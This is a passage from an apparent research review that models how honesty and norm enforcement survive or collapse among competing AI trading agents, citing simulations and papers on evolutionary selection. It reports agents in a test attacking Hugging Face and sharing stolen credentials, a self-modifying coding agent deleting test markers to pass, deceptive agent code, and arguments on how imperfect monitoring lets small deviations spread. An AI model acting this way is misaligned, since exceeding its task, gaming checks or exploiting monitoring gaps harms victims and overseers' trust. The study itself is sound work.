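Groups that do worse than they could are also vulnerable to what game theorists call a *secret handshake*. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* explains that mutants can imitate residents when dealing with them, but recognise one another and do something more profitable together. Among the farms, such mutants could share after trading with a resident and keep their beer after trading with another mutant. Among liars, a secret handshake favours honesty, because a few agents that tell the truth only to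 each other will earn more than the rest.

### Copying the majority

Henrich and Boyd proposed a way to stop the unravelling without a recursive rule. In their model, people mostly copy whoever earns the most but also have a slight tendency to copy the most common behavior.

A slight tendency to conform can't preserve cooperation by itself, because a defector avoids the full burden of cooperating every time. But when nearly everyone cooperates, punishers rarely have anything to do, so people who don't punish gain very little. If 1% of intended actions fail, and punishing someone hurts the punisher half as much as the person punished, people need to give the majority's behaviour a weight of only about 0.5% to keep punishing. The gain is even smaller at higher levels, where people punish those who failed to punish, because one person has to defect by mistake and another has to overlook it by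 mistake before anyone needs to act. At some level, even the weakest tendency to conform is enough to sustain punishment, which protects the level below, and so on down to cooperation.

Developers may conform in a similar way, for instance by leaving a common default setting switched on. However, Henrich and Boyd's punishers give up some payoff only when someone misbehaves. A purchasing agent has to check every shipment, including the honest ones, so it gains every round by dropping enforcement. Conformity would have to be strong enough to outweigh that gain.

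There is some evidence that groups of people learn to enforce norms together. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (Baum and Richerson, 2025), groups of ten undergraduates played a game in which they could contribute to a common good and punish those who didn't. Punishment worked better when more players joined in. Each group passed on written advice or some of its members to the next, and over these "generations" the groups came to coordinate their punishment of defectors. The players could write messages to one another, which must have made coordination easier.

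Researchers still dispute how far punishment depends on competition between groups. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, argue that even modest punishment can support a great deal of cooperation without such competition. Both sides usually mean fines when they discuss punishment. *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* treats exclusion as a separate form of punishment. The difference is important for trading agents, because an agent that excludes an otherwise useful partner gives up everything it would have earned from the partnership.

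### Pragmatic enforcement

Norm enforcers do badly when they are rare because they refuse most partners and still give beer away. Chassang's solution is a *pragmatic norm enforcer*, which follows the norm only when enough others do.

Let p be the share of pragmatic enforcers in the population. When p is below a first threshold, which must be at least half, pragmatic enforcers trade with anyone and keep all their beer. Above it, they trade only with each other. They start to share with humans when p passes a second threshold, and they share the full amount s when p passes a third.

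By Proposition 4, pragmatic enforcers hold the population at least half the time in the long run if the second threshold is at least as high as the first and also at least 1/(2 − s). For farms that eventually share half their beer, 1/(2 − s) is two thirds. Under these conditions, pragmatic enforcers never invest less than selfish farms, whatever the mix. While they are rare, they act like selfish farms and do equally well, so they can reach the first threshold by drift. After that, trading only with each other gives them an advantage. They begin to share only when this advantage is large enough to cover the beer they give away.

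The guarantee of one half is conservative. In a numerical check, Chassang used thresholds of 50%, 85% and 95% and a full share of one half. With those values and 10 farms, the two-type formula gives pragmatic enforcers about 99% of the long run, compared with 0.2% for ordinary norm enforcers.

If honest agents copied this policy exactly, they would lie while liars were the majority, which breaks the first part of the norm. They could stay silent instead, which would protect them equally well in the example game because a lie and an empty report are worth the same to both sides. But if they all waited for others to speak first, none would find out that honest agents had become the majority. They also have less need to wait than the farms do, because in the example game honest agents earn more than liars once they make up 5.6% of the population.

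It would make more sense for only the shunning of non-enforcers to be conditional. An agent could always tell the truth and stop dealing with liars, but shun non-enforcers only once most agents had the same rule. The first developer to adopt the rule would lose nothing, because its agent would not have to give up any partners until then. But because an inactive rule has no effect, nothing would stop other developers from removing it before most agents had it.

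### What happened in the simulation

Chassang tested four constitutions, running each one ten times. Each run had 100 farms, all starting with the same constitution, and lasted 100 rounds. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna made the decisions. In each round, every farm had a 25% chance that the model would rewrite one of its principles from scratch, using only what had happened to the farm in that round. The model then revised every constitution as a whole.

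All four constitutions told farms to return at least 50% of their beer to humans, but the pragmatic one lowered this to 30% when the trading partner had made no commitment to share. The enforcers also had to reject partners who wouldn't commit to at least 40%, and the norm enforcers had the recursive rule as well. The pragmatic farms learned what share of all beer had gone to humans in the last round. If it was above 40%, they applied all their trading restrictions. Otherwise, they required only that a partner return some beer.

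| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Beer sent to humans | Beer produced | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99.1% |
| Altruistic enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 91.8% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76.3% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 76.5% |

Enforcement clearly helped, but it is much less clear that the recursive rule did. Norm enforcers sent a larger share of their beer to humans than ordinary enforcers did, though the difference was only borderline significant (p = 5.9%). They also rejected so many trades that they produced 17% less, and humans received almost the same amount. In an honest market, shunning honest agents that don't enforce would also block genuine trades.

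Pragmatic enforcers sent humans about 25% more beer than norm enforcers did. Both groups completed nearly the same proportion of trades, so the increase came almost entirely from sending a larger share. Chassang suggests that pragmatic enforcers were selective when it didn't harm their own growth. Repetition is a simpler explanation that may also contribute. The pragmatic constitution mentions returning beer to humans in three principles and the altruist one in only one, so a rewrite was less likely to remove every reminder from the pragmatic constitution. Testing a constitution that only repeated the instruction to share would help separate the two explanations.

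The pragmatic constitution also did best with two weaker models. With Qwen3-8B it kept the share at 34.4%, compared with 27.1% for the norm enforcers. With gpt-5-mini, which Chassang ran only once per set-up, the share reached 42.1% under one method of choosing which principle to rewrite and 39.9% under another. Under the second method, the norm enforcers did slightly worse than the ordinary ones, which is another reason to doubt that the recursive rule adds much in practice.

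Sharing declined under all four constitutions. By rounds 80 to 100, farms that had started with any of the first three sent about 6% of their beer to humans. The pragmatic farms shared more than the other enforcers throughout.

Some of this decline would have happened without any competition. A constitution has room for ten principles, and the random rewrite could replace any of them, so a given principle had a 2.5% chance of being rewritten each round. Its chance of surviving these rewrites was about 50% after 27 rounds and about 8% after 100. The general revisions removed more principles. The constitution was also a farm's only memory, so the commitment to humans took up space that could hold notes on which seeds grew best. Chassang reports that farms seldom became purely selfish at once. Their commitments grew weaker or acquired conditions, and advice about growth and seeds gradually replaced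 them.

In the proof of Proposition 1, enforcement disappears first and sharing last. In the simulation, however, many farms had largely stopped sharing by the end of a run but were still rejecting trades. This may be because sharing reduced a farm's investment in every round, while refusing a trade reduced it only when the farm met a partner it disliked. Honest agents could also give up candour before enforcement, since candour lowers the sender's payoff in every round. They might then shun one another over an honesty rule that none of them still followed.

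### What if agents can't read each other's rules?

Chassang considers the model's strongest assumption to be that constitutions are readable. Anthropic, for instance, has published details of the constitution that guides its Claude models, but outsiders can't easily check that Claude applies it in every important decision. A thorough check might also expose a firm's internal information and trade secrets.

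Agents could instead judge each other by conduct, which Chassang suggests for further work. This would let them identify liars, but not honest agents that have stopped enforcing. Perc notes that when everyone contributes, nobody can tell those who would punish a free rider from those who wouldn't. Two purchasing agents that have met only truthful suppliers have identical records, even if one checks every shipment and the other checks none. Agents therefore can't apply the recursive rule based on conduct alone until someone lies.

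Agents can misunderstand each other's rules even when they can read them. Qwen3-8B and gpt-5-mini had trouble interpreting their partners' constitutions, so Chassang gave them summaries. Suppose each honest norm enforcer wrongly rejects another 10% of the time, while liars always accept each other. Two norm enforcers then trade in only 81% of their meetings, and r falls from 1.2 to 0.97. In a population of 100, their long-run share drops from almost 100% to about 6%. With these payoffs, the norm can tolerate an error rate of at most about 9%.

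*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) shows how much can depend on perfect transparency. In its model, firms buy machines whose software divides output between goods for people and new machines. If buyers can read the software exactly, they pay less for machines that devote too much output to copying themselves, so firms use fewer of them and the efficient outcome is stable. If buyers see only a noisy signal of a machine's performance, however accurate, the efficient outcome is unstable, and in the only stable outcome, machines produce nothing but machines.

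This happens because small deviations are profitable and hard to see. A smaller deviation brings a smaller advantage, but the market's ability to penalise it shrinks much faster. A machine that copies itself very slightly too often therefore always gains on the others, and a still more selfish machine can follow.

Something similar could happen with small lies. In the example game, a lie saves its sender 1, and detection loses it future deals worth 18. If a lie one tenth as large saves 0.1 and partners notice it only 1% of the time, the expected loss is 0.18, which is still more than the lie saves. If a lie one hundredth as large saves 0.01 and partners notice it one time in 10,000, the expected loss is only 0.0018. When the chance of detection falls with the square of the lie's size, as it does here, every lie smaller than about an eighteenth of the original is profitable. Suppliers might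 all round their stock figures up a little without anyone losing a partner.

The rest of Ely and Szentes's result may not carry over. Their economy collapses because each small deviation makes the next one possible. Buyers who notice that stock figures usually run 2% high can correct for it. If a supplier then adds another 2%, it will stand out as much as before to buyers who compare its figure with the true one. But if buyers compare it only with what other suppliers report, the exaggeration can keep growing.

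### How rules spread, and who makes the agents

The long-run results assume that mutations turn enforcers selfish as often as they turn selfish farms into enforcers. Chassang calls this optimistic, because there are many ways to weaken or forget a principle and few ways to rediscover it. If mutations to selfishness are ten times as common as the reverse, the pragmatic enforcers' share in the 10-farm example falls from 99% to about 90%. If they are a hundred times as common, it falls to about 49%. At the tenfold ratio, the share of honest norm enforcers with r = 1.2 would drop from 84% to 34% in a population of 10 but would hardly change in a population of 100.

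These calculations apply only when mutations are rare enough for one takeover to finish before the next mutant appears. In the simulation, about 25 farms had a principle rewritten each round, which is far too often to meet that condition. This may be why even the pragmatic farms declined, although Proposition 4 favours them.

Agents may also pick up ideas from one another without copying a whole constitution. Chassang gives the example of OpenAI's agents attacking the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The agents shared discoveries and stolen credentials on a message board. One recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued, reasoning that its peers were doing it. Another saw other agents break into the company's systems, judged it "clearly unethical" and refused to take part. An excuse for lying could spread in the same way, persuading other agents before the liars had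 gained anything by lying.

Exclusion also requires agents to depend on many separate partners. Chassang acknowledges that a population can't discipline itself if production becomes heavily concentrated, but adds that a few companies could supply most of the language models while the agents built on them remained diverse. In the models of norm enforcement, mutants that trade among themselves can overcome sharing norm enforcers once they make up a third of the farms, and liars can overcome honest norm enforcers at about 55% when r is 1.2. These limits suggest that if a developer supplied 60% of the agents in a market and dropped the honesty norm from all of them at once, those agents would find enough partners among themselves to do better than the honest norm enforcers.

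## What changes when the mutation is a developer's update?

In most of the models so far, mutants appear one at a time, by chance. But when a developer releases a new version of its AI sales agent, thousands of copies can change on the same day, in a way the developer chose. A handful of developers may supply most of the market, and they copy one another's ideas.

Hammond and colleagues liken training a model to the growth of a single organism. They compare natural selection to the choices that developers, consumers and regulators make about which models to use, ban or copy. The results about invasion and drift rely on this comparison, and researchers disagree about how far it holds.

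### Do AI systems evolve by natural selection?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition among corporations and militaries will favour AI agents that deceive others and gain power. The argument starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, all of which AI systems meet: individuals differ, some leave more copies than others, and copies resemble their originals. In nature, altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as between relatives or between partners who can return a favour, and Hendrycks expects these circumstances to be missing once AI far surpasses people. That worry applies less to two trading agents of similar ability, because they still have something to gain from each other.

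In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but consider those conditions a bare minimum. They point out that in typical cases of natural selection, changes are small and each individual inherits from only a few parents. AI engineers, by contrast, make large changes whose effects they partly foresee, and companies borrow from their competitors. Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI development to the domestication of animals, in which breeders can select for docility, so even fierce competition need not produce selfish animals. But they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

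Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people define success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. However, they find the comparison with domestic animals too reassuring. People bred animals for traits that did not affect human control, but they select AI for intelligence, which may make it better at deceiving people and escaping (HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*). Imperfect control of reproduction also favours whatever can evade that control.

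They also object that many people select among AI systems. A company may select for docility, but others can modify an openly released model and select for something else. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), replies that having many breeders is normal. Thousands of people bred today's dogs and crops separately, and their varied tastes led to varied breeds. A Darwinian case for deception would require deceptiveness to be heritable and deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations. Boudry sees the opposite happening, because AI labs respond to deception by retraining their models.

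In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry largely accepts this but notes that dog breeders knew nothing about genes either. Boudry also argues that deception makes no difference to a deployed model's future, whereas a moth that fools birds leaves more offspring.

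This last argument seems too strong for trading agents. If a sales agent closes more deals by hiding defects, its owner has a reason to keep using it, and other developers have a reason to copy it. Retraining is also a weaker safeguard here, because the agent deceives another firm's agent, and the developer's own customer gains from the lie and may never report it.

Invasion analysis assumes only that successful policies become more common, which both sides accept. They disagree mostly about what people select for, whether people can see what they are getting, and how close AI is to escaping human control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for measurable thresholds because regulators cannot otherwise tell when a system has become evolvable enough to need special controls.

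### Selection without a plan

An experiment shows that a market can change AI agents in ways nobody chose. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave arithmetic problems to 20 agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. New agents with rewritten copies of the most profitable agents' instructions replaced those that went bankrupt. The model received neither the payment rules nor any feedback.

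One market charged agents for every token, or piece of text, they produced, but did not penalise wrong answers. Over 25 rounds, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Agents that worked through a problem used more tokens and went bankrupt, and the survivors had instructions such as "no reasoning, no steps shown, no explanation". In a control version without selection, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, though this change was not statistically significant. Rewriting the instructions therefore does not explain the fall on its own.

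These agents never dealt with one another, so the experiment did not test honesty. But checking a partner's report also uses tokens. In a market where tokens cost money and liars are rare, enforcement could disappear in the same way, without any developer deciding to weaken the norm.

### When buyers cannot see small deviations

Ely and Szentes's economy of self-copying machines is a useful test of the domestication argument because people stay in charge throughout. Firms choose which machines to buy and how much electricity to give them, and they could unplug any machine. Even so, the good outcome is stable only if buyers can read the software exactly. The reason is easiest to see from how the machines reproduce.

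Each machine's software contains a number h. The machine first makes h copies of itself, then uses its remaining capacity to make goods for people. In the efficient outcome h = 1, so each machine replaces itself once. If buyers can see h, the market can set a price of zero for any machine with a higher h, and firms then give it too little electricity to spread. If buyers cannot see h at all, a machine with h = 1.01 gets the same electricity as the others and leaves 1% more copies per generation, so its descendants take over the population.

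In between, buyers see the number of copies a machine made plus a random error of at most a in either direction. A reading above 1 + a proves that the machine is making too many copies. Ely and Szentes consider the worst case for such a machine, in which the market destroys all its copies whenever the reading is that high. It still spreads if

h · G(1 + a − h) > 1,

where G(x) is the chance that the error is no larger than x.

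As an invented example, suppose that a = 0.1 and that errors become steadily rarer towards the two extremes. Buyers then catch a machine with h = 1.05 about 12.5% of the time, and it dies out because its growth factor, 1.05 × 0.875, is below 1. They catch a machine with h = 1.01 only 0.5% of the time, so its growth factor is 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, and it spreads. Better monitoring reduces the size of the deviations that can spread, but never to zero. With errors a tenth as large, the largest deviation that can spread falls from about 2% to about 0.02%.

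The result depends on extreme errors being rare. If all errors between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the machine with h = 1.01 about 5% of the time, and a market that destroyed the machine's copies would keep it out. Ely and Szentes exclude this case by assuming the probability of an error falls smoothly to zero at the limits.

Their model weakens the domestication argument, since human buyers can select for what they want and still lose control if they observe performance imperfectly. But nobody in the model can modify software. A real developer that noticed the problem could correct every copy with one update. A developer could also make the problem worse by trying deviations of several sizes, since it would soon find that 1% works and 5% does not.

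### Updates have a direction

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models how much faster such a search is than natural selection. Individuals choose between two actions, and a change in the environment raises the best frequency for choosing one of them from 40% to 60%. At first, only one individual in 10,000 has the new best behaviour. The loss is the growth the population forgoes by behaving in the old way.

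| How the population adapts | Generations needed to cut the loss to 1% of its initial level |
|---|---|
| Natural selection alone | 145 |
| Selection plus learning that offspring inherit | 22 |
| Selection, inherited learning and a search for better variants | 6.2 |

Natural selection is slow because the rare individuals with the right behaviour have to multiply until they dominate. Learning and search remove this wait, and they work even if nobody starts with that behaviour. This contrast probably applies to an honesty norm too, since a developer can create a profitable type of agent without waiting for it to appear by chance. The figures do not apply, because the individuals in this model don't interact.

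In the earlier account of how enforcement collapses, liars recovered only after nearly all agents had stopped checking. A developer looking for profitable behaviour would discover lying sooner, perhaps soon after unconditional truth-tellers passed the 63% threshold. More than a third of agents would still be checking then, enough for enforcement to recover. Updates aimed at profit could therefore produce frequent small outbreaks of lying instead of a rare collapse.

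Foresight also makes deterrence possible. Unlike Chassang's farms, a developer can predict that its agents would lose their partners if they lied, and decide not to release a version that lies. A developer that understands the purpose of checking can also keep it when it makes no difference to current earnings, which would prevent enforcement from being lost through drift.

All of this depends on what the developer measures. Lo and Zhao prove that a search aimed at the wrong target reaches it just as fast as it would reach the right one, and that trying more variants only speeds it up. Natural selection can eventually correct the population's behaviour, because it acts on actual results, but the correction is slow when the error is small. If the best frequency is 60% and developers aim at 55%, then by Lo and Zhao's formula selection would take about 450 generations to reduce the loss a hundredfold.

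If a developer scores its purchasing agent on the number of deals closed, an honest conditional cooperator will score worse than an agent that trusts everyone, because it refuses some deals. A thorough search will remove those refusals. Lo and Zhao mention a real case of an AI system removing a check. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a set of coding agents that modify their own code and keep the versions that score well. One version got a perfect score on a test for fabricated tool use by deleting the markers the test relied on.

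### One release can change half the market

A norm that survives when liars are rare may not survive many at once. As the example game shows, the number it can withstand depends on how long partnerships last.

Suppose first that δ = 0.5, so partnerships last two rounds on average, and that honest conditional cooperators catch every lie. Two honest agents earn 4 each. If a share x of the population lies, honest agents earn 4(1 − x) − x on average and liars earn 3(1 − x), so liars earn more once x exceeds one half. If partnerships last ten rounds on average, honest agents earn 20(1 − x) − x, and liars earn more only once they make up over about 94% of the population.

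| Average partnership | Share of lies caught | Share of liars above which lying spreads | Share of honest agents above which honesty spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 rounds | 100% | 83% | 17% |
| 10 rounds | 100% | 94% | 6% |
| 10 rounds | 20% | 72% | 28% |

A developer with 60% of a market could therefore overturn honesty in one release if partnerships lasted two rounds, but not if they lasted ten. Large updates can also restore honesty. A developer with a tenth of the market can pass the 6% mark in a day, and its honest agents will then earn more than the liars if partnerships last ten rounds and agents catch every lie. This weakens the earlier conclusion that a large dishonest population rarely recovers.

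A developer that overturns honesty also harms itself. When partnerships last two rounds, its agents earn 4 each before the update. If it has 60% of the market and makes all its agents lie, they earn 1.2 each, while the remaining honest agents earn 1. Its agents earn more than their competitors but much less than before, so a developer is more likely to overturn honesty by mistake than on purpose.

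An update that removes checking can make lying more profitable than honesty, even if it creates no liars. Suppose again that partnerships last ten rounds, and that everyone is an honest conditional cooperator until a developer with half the market releases a version that no longer checks its partners. If the remaining enforcers catch every lie, a newly arrived liar earns 16.5 on average, less than the 20 that honest agents earn. Lying would earn more than honesty only if over 63% of agents didn't check. If the enforcers catch only 20% of lies, that threshold falls to 48%, so the same update crosses it and the liar earns about 20.4.

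The developer's update removes half the enforcement immediately, whereas a single mutant would be extremely unlikely to do so by drift. In a population of 10,000, a lone truth-teller has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of multiplying to half the population before its line dies out.

The consequences would be mild at first, because liars would peak at well under 1% and enforcement would then recover. If the developer had more than about 72% of the market, there would be too few enforcers for enforcement to recover, and liars would take over.

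### A few developers instead of many agents

Evolutionary models usually treat artificial agents as independent. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents may act together because one company owns them, and calls for models with one level for agents and another for the organisations behind them.

If a market has a million agents but only ten developers of equal size, it drifts like a population of ten. Suppose half the developers enforce the norm and each then copies a randomly chosen developer. The share of enforcers typically changes by about 16 percentage points, compared with half a point for 10,000 independent agents. A large number of agents therefore gives little protection against drift or a lucky takeover. In Chassang's farming game, a selfish mutant that has a 2.6% chance of taking over ten farms would have about a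 20% chance of taking over five.

Having few developers can also discourage lying. Suppose every agent tells the truth unconditionally, so nobody enforces the norm, and partnerships again last ten rounds. A single liar would invade easily. But if a developer updates all its agents to lie, they also meet each other. If the developer's market share is m, each of its agents earns 30 in a partnership with another developer's agent and 0 with one of its own kind, or 30(1 − m) on average. This exceeds the 20 it would earn by telling the truth only if m is below one third.

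In general, lying is profitable for the developer only if

m < c/b.

The protection disappears if the developer's agents can recognise one another, for instance by a private signal, and tell each other the truth. They then earn 30 from outsiders and 20 from each other.

| Developer's market share | Its agents tell the truth | Its agents lie to everyone | Its agents lie only to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
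| 10% | 20 | 27 | 29 |
| 30% | 20 | 21 | 27 |
| 50% | 20 | 15 | 25 |

Recognizing each other also helps liars against agents that do enforce the norm. When partnerships last ten rounds and detection is certain, liars that spare each other earn more than honest conditional cooperators once they make up about 45% of the population. Liars that deceive everyone need to make up 94%.

The number of developers can decide whether agents stay honest when nobody enforces honesty and agents cannot recognise their own kind. With four equal developers, each gains 2.5 per partnership by making its agents lie, whatever the other three do. If all four do so, their agents' earnings fall from 20 to 0. With only two equal developers, each would lose 5 by switching to lies, whatever the other does.

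That protection assumes a developer wants its agents to earn as much as possible, but the developer may care more about beating its rival. If one of the two developers makes its agents lie, they earn 15 instead of 20, but the rival's truthful agents earn only 5. Customers who compare the two products will switch to the lying agents, and their developer will gain market share even though each of its agents earns less.

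A developer can also help sustain the norm by enforcing it whatever happens to its own earnings. Han and colleagues review models in which a small number of artificial agents with fixed behaviour change what everyone else does. In the example game, a developer with 10% of the market could have its agents always check partners and shun liars. Even if all the other agents became liars, its agents would earn 1.1 each and the liars 0.3. If the other developers followed earnings, they would then copy the enforcer, and dishonesty could not last.

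### Developers copy one another

Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens when innovations pass freely between lineages. For an honesty norm, this copying means that deviations no longer arise independently.

A steady supply of liars helps to preserve enforcement, just as Tkadlec and colleagues found that a steady supply of defectors helps to preserve cooperation. Independent agents could provide that supply, with about 1% of them lying at any time. Large developers would provide it in bursts. If ten developers each run a tenth of the agents, and each developer's agents all lie together for a separate 1% of the time, then a tenth of all agents lie for 10% of the time and none lie for the other 90%.

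If lies are always detected, enforcers earn an average of 0.09 more per partnership than unconditional truth-tellers, whether liars appear steadily or in bursts. But suppose that checking lowers earnings by 0.05 per partnership. With a steady 1% of liars, enforcers are always ahead by 0.04. With bursts, they are behind by 0.05 most of the time and ahead by 0.85 during an outbreak. A developer that compares results each quarter would usually conclude that checking is a waste and remove it, and other developers could copy that decision before the next outbreak. Results that assume a steady flow of independent mutants are therefore less reassuring for AI agents.

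Several medium-sized developers can also be as dangerous as one large one if they copy each other. Suppose five developers each have 20% of the market, partnerships last ten rounds, and agents catch 20% of lies. One developer stops checking to save computing time, and the others start to copy it when they notice that its agents do just as well. Once three developers have stopped, 60% of agents no longer check and lying becomes profitable, though enforcement could still recover from an outbreak. Once a fourth stops, only 20% of agents enforce the norm, below the 28% needed for recovery, and liars can take over.

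No developer in this example has a large share of the market, and none has released an agent that lies. The fifth developer cannot prevent the takeover by changing its own agents, because they already enforce the norm. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem when several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment, since failures can arise between agents that no single organisation controls. The fifth developer would need to persuade only one of the others to start checking again before liars spread, which would bring enforcement back to 40%.

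## What happens when agents built on different models share one population?

In the examples so far, every developer's agents could follow the same few policies. But agents from different developers run on different language models, which may respond differently to the same instruction. If users can see whose agent earns more, they may switch to it, changing the mix of agents in the population even if no developer releases an update.

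Most experiments on this question keep the models fixed and let only users' choices or agents' strategies change. Others, such as *Evolving Deception* (2026), study agents that themselves evolve through competition.

### Users who switch to whatever earns more

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users whose AI assistants played group games for them. Each user had one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and one of two attitudes, collective or selfish. The models had written strategies for each attitude and turned them into short programs, and each assistant ran a randomly chosen one of these programs.

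There were three games, each lasting 20 rounds:

- **Public goods:** Each player keeps 1 unit or puts it into a pool, which doubles and is shared equally.
- **Collective risk:** Each player keeps or gives up 1 unit, and everyone receives 2 if at least half give.
- **Common resource:** Players harvest something like a forest, which runs out if too many take too much.

Players saw how many others had cooperated in the last round, but not which ones. After at least four games, each user looked at one other user's earnings and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if those earnings were higher. A user's model or attitude occasionally changed at random. The simulation ran for 2,000 generations and was repeated 100 times for each game and group size.

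The table shows how the populations ended up. Welfare is 0% when the players together earn the least the game allows and 100% when they earn the most.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

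The selfish attitude won in all three games when groups were large, but the winning model varied. Selfish GPT agents made up 65% of the population in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game. In the resource game, selfish Claude agents were the most common, at 38%.

A model that does well in small groups may do badly in large ones. In the resource game with groups of four, 84% of users ended up with Gemini, about half of them with the selfish attitude, and welfare was still 91%. But when Willis and colleagues put 64 Gemini agents in one group and gave them all the collective attitude, welfare was only about 50%.

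These games measure cooperation, not honesty, since no agent tells another anything. The nearest equivalent for honesty is a shared database of anonymous supplier ratings, where everyone gains from accurate entries but each agent would rather not reveal its best supplier. Because the ratings are anonymous, agents can't identify a cheat and refuse to deal with it, so the experiment shows what may happen when agents can't enforce the norm. It is less informative about two firms that trade directly and can stop dealing with each other.

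### Why larger groups did worse

The public goods game gives players much less reason to contribute in a large group. A player who contributes 1 unit gets back an equal share of the doubled unit, which is 2/4 = 0.5 in a group of four and 2/64 = 0.03 in a group of 64. The player therefore loses 0.5 in the small group and 0.97 in the large one. To keep the loss at 0.5 in the large group, contributions would have to be multiplied by 32 instead of 2. The experiment changed the incentive along with the group size, so it can't separate their effects.

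Retaliation is also less effective in a large group. In a group of four, players easily notice when one of their three partners stops contributing and can stop too, but one defector among 63 partners hardly changes the number who contribute. Because players can't single out the defector, anyone who retaliates also hurts those who contributed.

Another reason, Willis and colleagues suggest, is that small groups sometimes consist entirely of collective players and do very well. If 40% of users are collective, a collective user's three partners are all collective about 6% of the time. With 63 partners, the chance is about one in 10^25. However, the results barely changed when each user played 16 games per generation instead of four, which should have evened out lucky groupings. A lasting difference in average earnings therefore seems to matter more than luck, and strategies that respond to their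 partners could produce such a difference.

Weak selection probably also helped the collective attitude survive. Even when a user with the worst possible score looked at one with the best, the first copied the second only 73% of the time. If earnings had not mattered at all, random changes would have kept about half the users collective. When the researchers made users more responsive to earnings, the collective share generally fell. Larger groups still carried the greater risk of poor outcomes.

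### Agents that play in pairs

Cooperation did better in a study by Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in which pairs of agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Four models wrote strategies with aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes in response to three prompt styles. Each simulated population had 12 agents, all using strategies from the same model and prompt style. Agents that earned more left more copies, until all 12 had the same attitude.

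When the population started with four agents of each attitude, the cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral one in the other two. The aggressive attitude won between 2% and 27% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Even when eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive, in every combination that attitude won less often than the 67% expected by chance.

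Mistakes weakened this resistance. When 10% of moves went wrong at random, the aggressive attitude won more often in all 12 combinations with balanced populations. With mistakes and an aggressive majority, it won 52% to 77% of the time.

The setup favours cooperation, an objection García and Traulsen raised to an older model in which two of the three strategies were cooperative. Under the default prompt, the neutral agents of three of the four models cooperated with one another almost every time, so a balanced population began with about eight cooperators and four aggressors. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the cooperative and neutral attitudes each won about 49% of the time, as expected if they earned the same and chance decided between them. Each run stopped once one attitude had taken over, so the study can't show whether aggressive agents could return after a period of drift.

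Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open why these results look better than those of Willis and colleagues, but mentions population size and selection method as possible reasons. Playing in pairs seems at least as likely an explanation, because each match lasted 1,000 rounds and an agent that saw its partner defect could retaliate against only that partner.

The study compares models but does not mix them, and Zúñiga Bolívar names mixed populations as a question for later work. The same is true of an older experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024). Twelve agents running on one model took turns giving away part of their resources, and the recipient got twice what the donor gave. Donors could see how the recipient had recently treated others. After each generation, the richest six agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before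 writing their own.

Over ten generations, cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, showed little improvement among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents and declined among GPT-4o agents. Each model had only five runs, and Claude succeeded in three. In those three, the first generation gave away at least 50% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed.

Selection may not fully explain these trends. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Each model may have tended to shift strategies in one direction when rewriting them, regardless of which strategies earned more. Testing this would require comparing new agents' strategies against a fixed set of partners, which Vallinder and Hughes left for future research. An honesty norm could strengthen or weaken in the same way if developers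 use language models to rewrite their agents' instructions.

### Agents that read each other's code

Chassang's farms could read one another's rules before trading. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave agents a similar ability and added a type that tries to deceive. All the agents ran on one model, Kimi-K2, but they had different goals. Some aimed only to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to use deception wherever it helped.

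The agents played by writing programs, and each program could read the opponent's code before choosing its moves. After each match, each agent could study the other's program and rewrite its own. The deceptive agents sometimes wrote code that seemed designed to mislead a reader, which the other two types rarely did, but they did not earn substantially more than their opponents.

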